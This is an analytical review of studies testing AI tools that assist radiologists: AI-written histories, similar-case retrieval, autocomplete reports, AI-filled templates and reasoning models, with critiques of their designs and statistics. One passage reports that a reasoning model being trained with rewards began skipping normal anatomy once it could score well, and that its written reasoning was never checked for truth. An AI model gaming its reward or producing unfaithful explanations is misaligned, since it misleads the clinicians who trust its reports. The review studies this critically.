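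The evidence on assistance is also more mixed than the proposal implies. Topol points to recent studies in which physicians working with generative AI did not show the expected gains, but in the MASAI trial, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers. Rajpurkar himself told Radiology Today that the evidence on cognitive biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that radiologists and AI might work together better with systems that look for many conditions at once. His company makes such a system, so he has an interest in the answer, but the point is fair. If he is right, the case for separation is weaker.

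Rajpurkar and Topol ask hospitals to test the three models in pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, and to publish the results. They don't claim to have tested the models themselves. They also expect hospitals to combine the models and switch between them, for instance by using the AI-first model at night and the doctor-first model when teaching residents. This flexibility is practical, but a pilot would need to fix in advance which model applies to which cases, or nobody could tell which one had worked.

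### How far the claim holds

Whether radiologists use AI mainly for sub-tasks depends a good deal on what counts as interpretation. If it means only the final diagnosis, radiologists still usually do it themselves, deciding what the findings mean and signing the report. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues likewise found that most reported language tools for radiology reports standardise terms, extract information or fill in templates, and don't write the impression on their own.

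But in Van der Gijp and colleagues' framework, perception and analysis are also parts of interpretation. Noticing a nodule is often the hardest part of the job, as the chest radiologists' worries show. By this definition, the claim is wrong about reported use, because finding features on scans is by far the most common use of AI in British departments. The claim fits the interviews better, although the radiologists interviewed also wanted help with unfamiliar scans and draft findings.

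Radiologists have used AI to help interpret images when looking for lung nodules on CT, cancer on mammograms, clots in the lungs, bleeding in the brain and injuries on X-rays. Most of these tools look for one kind of abnormality and leave the radiologist to interpret the case as a whole. How much they affect the diagnosis varies, since a department can run a tool on every scan while its radiologists dismiss most of the findings it marks.

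Hospitals could measure how radiologists use AI more directly than surveys do. For every 1,000 examinations, they could record how often each kind of AI output was ready in time, how often the radiologist opened it and how often the report changed afterwards. Those counts would show whether a history summary radiologists open every day affects their work more than a cancer detector they have but seldom consult.

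## Tests of AI tools that gather evidence and do parts of the radiologist's work

Every participant in the 2024 interviews liked the idea of a tool that summarises a patient's earlier scans, but they saw only mock-ups. Researchers have also built working tools that collect histories, find similar cases, draft reports or explain a scan in words. Their tests provide more evidence on time and satisfaction than on what the tools get wrong or leave out.

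### Histories written from the patient's record

*Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model*, a study of software for MRI requests, explains that staff may choose the wrong scan settings or leave out contrast dye if the request doesn't give enough of the patient's history. It also cites a systematic review that linked incomplete clinical information to less accurate and less confident reporting.

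Radiologists rarely meet the patient, so they may have to read many records in one session. Older software applied fixed rules to requests, but these rules work poorly on free text. A language model can combine clinic notes, laboratory results and earlier reports into a short history. *Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis* applies this idea to a patient's entire imaging record.

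De Donno, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Application of artificial intelligence in paediatric oncology imaging*, report that radiologists preferred histories written by language models to those in standard requests. That is encouraging, but a preference doesn't show how often the histories were wrong or incomplete. Those are separate questions, and a test needs a measure for each:

correctness = true statements in the history / all statements in the history,

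completeness = relevant facts in the history / relevant facts in the record.

Suppose the record of the 64-year-old man with the spot in his lung contains ten facts that matter for his CT scan. The AI's history includes nine of them, all accurate, and leaves out his tuberculosis. The history is 100% correct and 90% complete. Links to the original notes make correctness easy to check. Completeness takes much more work to measure, because someone has to read the whole record and decide which facts matter, and doctors may disagree about that.

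The history should be compared with what radiologists have now, which is the doctor's request. If the request mentioned only three of the ten facts, a history with nine would be a big improvement. But a polished history may not give the radiologist a reason to open the record, as an obviously incomplete request does.

### Finding similar cases

Software that finds similar cases compares images as lists of numbers called embeddings, as Cabitza's pro-hoc display did. The stored images whose embeddings are closest to the new scan's are called its nearest neighbours.

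The nearest neighbours can be so alike that each adds little to the others. *DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026) uses a large collection of figures from medical articles, in which one article may contain several near-identical pictures of the same disease. Three such pictures may all come from one patient, so they can seem to be stronger evidence for that disease than they are. They also don't show how a similar-looking disease would appear.

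DoubleTake therefore selects for contrast as well as similarity. It removes near-duplicates, prefers images from different articles and, where it can, keeps to the same type of scan. It then picks three images:

- the closest match to the new image;
- the image least like that first match among those ranked 20th to 200th in similarity to the new image;
- an image ranked 200th to 1,000th, chosen by a score.

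The score is

score = (*k* + 1) × *s*(new, candidate) × (1 − *s*(candidate, closest match)),

where *s* is the similarity between two images and *k* is the number of words the candidate's caption shares with the question. Take two candidates with the same *k*. One has a similarity of 0.75 to the new image and 0.90 to the closest match, so the product of the last two terms is 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075. The other has similarities of 0.70 and 0.60, which gives 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. It wins easily because it differs more from what the software has already found.

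No clinicians tested DoubleTake. It uses an AI model that can read both pictures and text to compare the new image with each of the three images. For each comparison, the model votes for one of two answers or abstains. The software then adds up the votes, weighted by the model's stated confidence.

Patel and Patel tested this on 176 pairs of images that look alike but need different answers to the same question. A pair counts as correct only if the AI model answers the question correctly for both images. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

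| AI model | Both images right, no examples | Both images right, DoubleTake | Single images right, no examples | Single images right, DoubleTake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 18.8% | 27.8% | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| **o1** | 21.7% | 33.0% | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Pro** | 29.6% | 43.8% | 61.9% | 64.2% |
| **Guessing** | 25% | | 50% | |

The score for matched pairs rose by 9 to 14 percentage points. The paper's text gives the increase as 13 to 25 points, which doesn't match its results. Accuracy on single images hardly changed, and radiologists usually diagnose one patient at a time.

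The two scores can diverge because a model that gives the same answer to both images always gets exactly one right. With DoubleTake, Gemini gave the same answer to both images in about 30 fewer pairs per 100. Pairs with two right answers rose by 14, but pairs in which it got both wrong or abstained on at least one rose by 16. So the model distinguished between the images more often but was not much better at telling which was which.

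Much of the gain also came from a final step in which the model processes both images of a pair together. Without that step, Gemini got 27.8% of pairs right, slightly fewer than with no examples. Contrast still seems to matter with the final step, since replacing the three chosen images with the three nearest neighbours lowered the score from 43.8% to 30.7%.

A radiologist might get more from contrasting images than these models did, but DoubleTake would first need to make sure that the images show a different diagnosis. It selects images that differ in appearance, and these may still show the same disease. For the man with the spot, it could show an unusual-looking cancer when the radiologist needs to see a tuberculosis scar. A tool for clinicians should choose from cases with confirmed diagnoses and show how each was confirmed, so that the radiologist can check the diagnosis as well as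 how similar the images look.

### Drafts that appear as the radiologist types

Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested software that suggests the next few words of a report. The software first lists the findings it predicts from the X-ray, and the radiologist corrects the list. As the radiologist types, its suggestion appears in grey, and the radiologist accepts it with the Tab key or ignores it by typing on. The software stops suggesting words when its estimated probability for the next word falls below 50%.

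Three radiologists each reported 50 chest X-rays with and without the software. The researchers mixed the order, so neither condition always came first.

| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist 1** | 72 seconds | 52 seconds | 68% |
| **Radiologist 2** | 143 seconds | 127 seconds | 66% |
| **Radiologist 3** | 134 seconds | 147 seconds | 41% |
| **Overall** | 114 seconds | 105 seconds | 59% |

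The overall time saving of about 8% was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), and only the first radiologist became significantly faster. The third radiologist was slower on average but still rated the software four out of five for improving writing speed.

The researchers measured time from the first keystroke to the last. This probably leaves out some of the time radiologists spent looking at the X-ray and correcting the AI's list before they started typing, so the true saving could be smaller.

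Pellegrini and colleagues also report that the software saved 18% of the time on complex reports, which they defined as those that took the radiologist a long time without AI. But some reports take a long time by chance, perhaps because the radiologist hesitated that day, and would usually go faster on another attempt with or without AI. Likewise, reports that happened to go quickly without AI should take longer the next time, and they did take 13% longer with it. When the researchers instead grouped the X-rays by what they showed, the largest saving, about 23%, was on those with a single finding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software helps most with complex cases.

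The evidence on quality is also limited. Other software extracted the main findings from each new report and compared them with those in the hospital's original report. Agreement was 0.40 without AI and 0.37 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study, with three radiologists and 50 X-rays, was too small to rule out a meaningful loss of quality. Each original report was also only one radiologist's reading, so the comparison can't show which report was right when they differed.

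Software that continues what a radiologist has written carries a subtler risk. If the radiologist starts a sentence with a mistake, the software may complete it fluently, and the radiologist could easily take this as agreement. Pellegrini and colleagues found that the suggestions depended on the X-ray but also on patterns of wording the model had learned. Radiologists can check a suggestion by looking at the relevant part of the X-ray before pressing Tab, but this uses up some of the time saved.

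### Templates that AI fills in

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reporting chest X-rays. Two medical students and six residents reported 35 X-rays from intensive care. They first typed reports in their own words, then filled in a template, and finally corrected a template that an AI had filled in. The sessions were at least two weeks apart.

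The template covered an enlarged heart, congestion, fluid around the lungs, shadows and collapsed areas of lung, each graded by severity. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of six experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time per X-ray, all readers** | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
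| **Time per X-ray, novices** | 114 seconds | 51 seconds | 31 seconds |
| **Time per X-ray, more experienced** | 62 seconds | 24 seconds | 19 seconds |
| **Agreement with experts, novices** | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| **Agreement with experts, more experienced** | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The template alone accounts for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. For the more experienced readers, the extra five seconds saved by the AI were not statistically significant. A hospital whose radiologists type their reports could therefore get most of the time savings from a good template. Radiologists who dictate might save less.

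All readers used the three methods in the same order on the same X-rays, so practice may explain some of the saving. Practice is less likely to explain the rise in agreement, because agreement barely changed between the first two sessions and rose only when the AI's answers appeared. But the experts and the AI had both graded X-rays with this kind of template, so agreement may have risen partly because readers learned how the hospital uses words such as "mild" and "moderate".

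The AI's agreement with the experts was 0.81, higher than that of the readers who corrected it, so on balance their corrections made the forms worse. Khoobi and colleagues had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported little trust in it. This looks like underreliance, but the researchers don't report separate results for where the AI was wrong, so we can't tell how often the readers were right to distrust it.

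Eye tracking showed that novices looked at each X-ray for 28 seconds when writing free text, 17 with the empty template and nine with the template containing the AI's answers. With either template, readers concentrated on the areas the form asked about and tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and structures outside the heart and lungs, which may be a drawback of the faster reading.

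This template had no field for a collapsed lung, which often shows at the top of the chest, or for broken bones. The experts graded only the items on the form, so missing a fracture would not have lowered a reader's score. Accuracy did improve on the listed findings, but the experiment couldn't detect a loss on the others. The empty template drew readers' eyes to the same areas, so this effect doesn't depend on AI.

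### Software that explains a scan in words

Some newer models write out their reasoning as well as a report. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded radiologists thinking aloud as they read 100 X-rays. They then used a language model to rewrite about 100,000 ordinary reports in the same style, and trained their own model on the results.

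When the language model rewrote the reports, it added statements that were not in the originals. One original report mentioned air and fluid around the right lung, a chest tube and a large heart. The rewritten version also said that the windpipe was clear and the ribs were normal. Those statements may be true, but the language model had only the report to go on. A model trained on such text could learn to write "the ribs are normal" because that sentence usually comes near the end, whether or not it has detected anything about the ribs. The researchers also told the language model to remove every reference to earlier scans, which may be the most important evidence for assessing a spot in the lung.

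In the next stage of training, the model earned a reward for listing the right abnormalities:

reward = number of abnormalities on both lists / number on either list.

If the patient has fluid and a large heart and the model lists fluid and pneumonia, the reward is 1/3. The researchers also penalised short answers, because the model had started to skip the normal parts of the anatomy once it could get the list right. The reward did not check whether the reasoning was true or had led to the answer. Because the training encouraged long, orderly explanations, an explanation's length is weak evidence of how thoroughly the model examined the X-ray.

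*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Two radiologists with at least ten years' experience tried it on ten cases. They read each scan without AI and then, after a short distraction, reviewed the same scan with the model's reasoning and a draft report they could copy and edit. They reported an average time of 26.25 minutes without AI and 13.13 minutes with it.

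That halving is badly confounded, because the radiologists had already found the abnormalities, reached a conclusion and written a report before they saw the AI's output. They would probably have been faster the second time even without AI, and Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that memory and reading order may have influenced the result. The radiologists should have read half the cases with AI first, and different radiologists should have read those cases without it.

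The 2025 X-ray experiment used the same fixed order with an extra step. Two radiologists read each X-ray without AI, then saw only a list of the AI's findings, and then saw its full reasoning and a draft report. In abnormal cases, the time fell from about 5.5 minutes without AI to 2.5 with the full output. It didn't fall in normal cases, because the hospital's reporting software already starts with a normal report that needs few changes.

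The radiologists said that the list alone saved them little time, even though they had seen the X-ray before. This is some evidence that memory doesn't explain the whole saving. But the reasoning always came with a draft to copy, so the draft alone may explain the rest. Adding a group that received only the draft would show whether the reasoning saved any time.

The CT experiment didn't measure accuracy, and the radiologists' ratings are hard to reconcile. They said they had missed nothing in their first reading, yet in all 20 responses they agreed that the AI had improved their final decision. They also nearly always strongly agreed that it had not biased them, but people who have been misled don't usually know it.

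Written reasoning is easier to check when each statement is linked to a place on the image. During the thinking-aloud sessions, radiologists could draw a box around the area they were describing, but Myronenko and colleagues didn't use the boxes to train the 2025 model. A radiologist who reads "small nodule in the right upper lobe" therefore has to find the nodule from the description. Boxes would make this faster, but radiologists wouldn't necessarily judge the advice more critically, since physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment accepted wrong advice about as often with boxes as with example images.

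### When the tool leaves something out

All of these tools select what to show the radiologist, and a selection can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the spot in the man's lung has a 20% chance of being cancer before anyone considers his history or the details of the scan, which is odds of 0.25. In this invented example, his smoking doubles the odds, the ragged edge triples them, and his old tuberculosis divides them by four. With all three facts,

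odds = 0.25 × 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.375,

a probability of about 27%. If the AI's summary leaves out the tuberculosis, the odds are 1.5 and the probability is 60%. The radiologist has weighed the evidence correctly and reached the wrong conclusion.

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong labels because they don't show the radiologist where to look. A radiologist who reads "fracture of the sixth rib" can check that rib. If the report doesn't mention a fracture, the radiologist has to search every rib to find out whether one was missed.

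| Tool | Checking a statement | Finding an omission |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-written history** | Open the note it came from | Read the whole record |
| **Similar cases** | Compare the images and their confirmed diagnoses | Think of the diagnosis that isn't there |
| **Draft or filled-in template** | Look at that part of the image | Search the whole image, including areas with no field on the form |
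| **Written reasoning** | Find the described feature on the scan | Read the scan without the AI |

Everything in the last column is the work that the tool was supposed to save.

Silence can also be much weaker evidence than it seems. Myronenko and colleagues tested NV-Reason-CT on scans from the US National Institutes of Health, including 43 with a blood clot in the lungs and 43 without. They report an F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms:

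F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed findings).

The score for clots was 0.28. The only plausible counts that give this score are seven clots detected, 36 missed and no false alarms. So the model would report no clot in 84% of scans with a clot (36 of 43) and 100% of scans without one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.84, the number by which a radiologist should multiply the odds of a clot when the model reports none. A radiologist who thought there was a 10% chance of a clot should lower that only to about 8.5%.

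For fluid around the lungs, the F1 score was 0.92, so silence about fluid means a good deal more. A radiologist who sees neither finding in a draft can't tell the difference from the draft. (The test covered one finding at a time, and the model might miss more or fewer clots when it writes a full report.)

Clinicians treat an AI tool's failure to flag something as evidence that it isn't there. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers using AI found far fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than they had found without it. It is reasonable to worry that the same thing happens with patient histories, but this still needs a direct test.

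Designers can make some omissions visible. A history could list what the software searched and what it failed to find, such as "no earlier chest CT in this hospital's archive; other hospitals not searched". It could also use fixed headings, so that a blank under "past infections" would prompt the radiologist to ask. But the gaze experiment suggests that people look where a form prompts them to, so fixed headings might make it easier to overlook a fact that fits under none of them.

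An experiment could measure the harm caused when an AI-written history omits an important fact. Researchers would take accurate histories and delete one important fact from half of them, then ask radiologists to interpret the scans with the full record a click away. They could count how often the missing fact changed the diagnosis and how often radiologists opened the record. A third group with only the doctor's original request would show whether an incomplete AI history is still better than what radiologists usually get.
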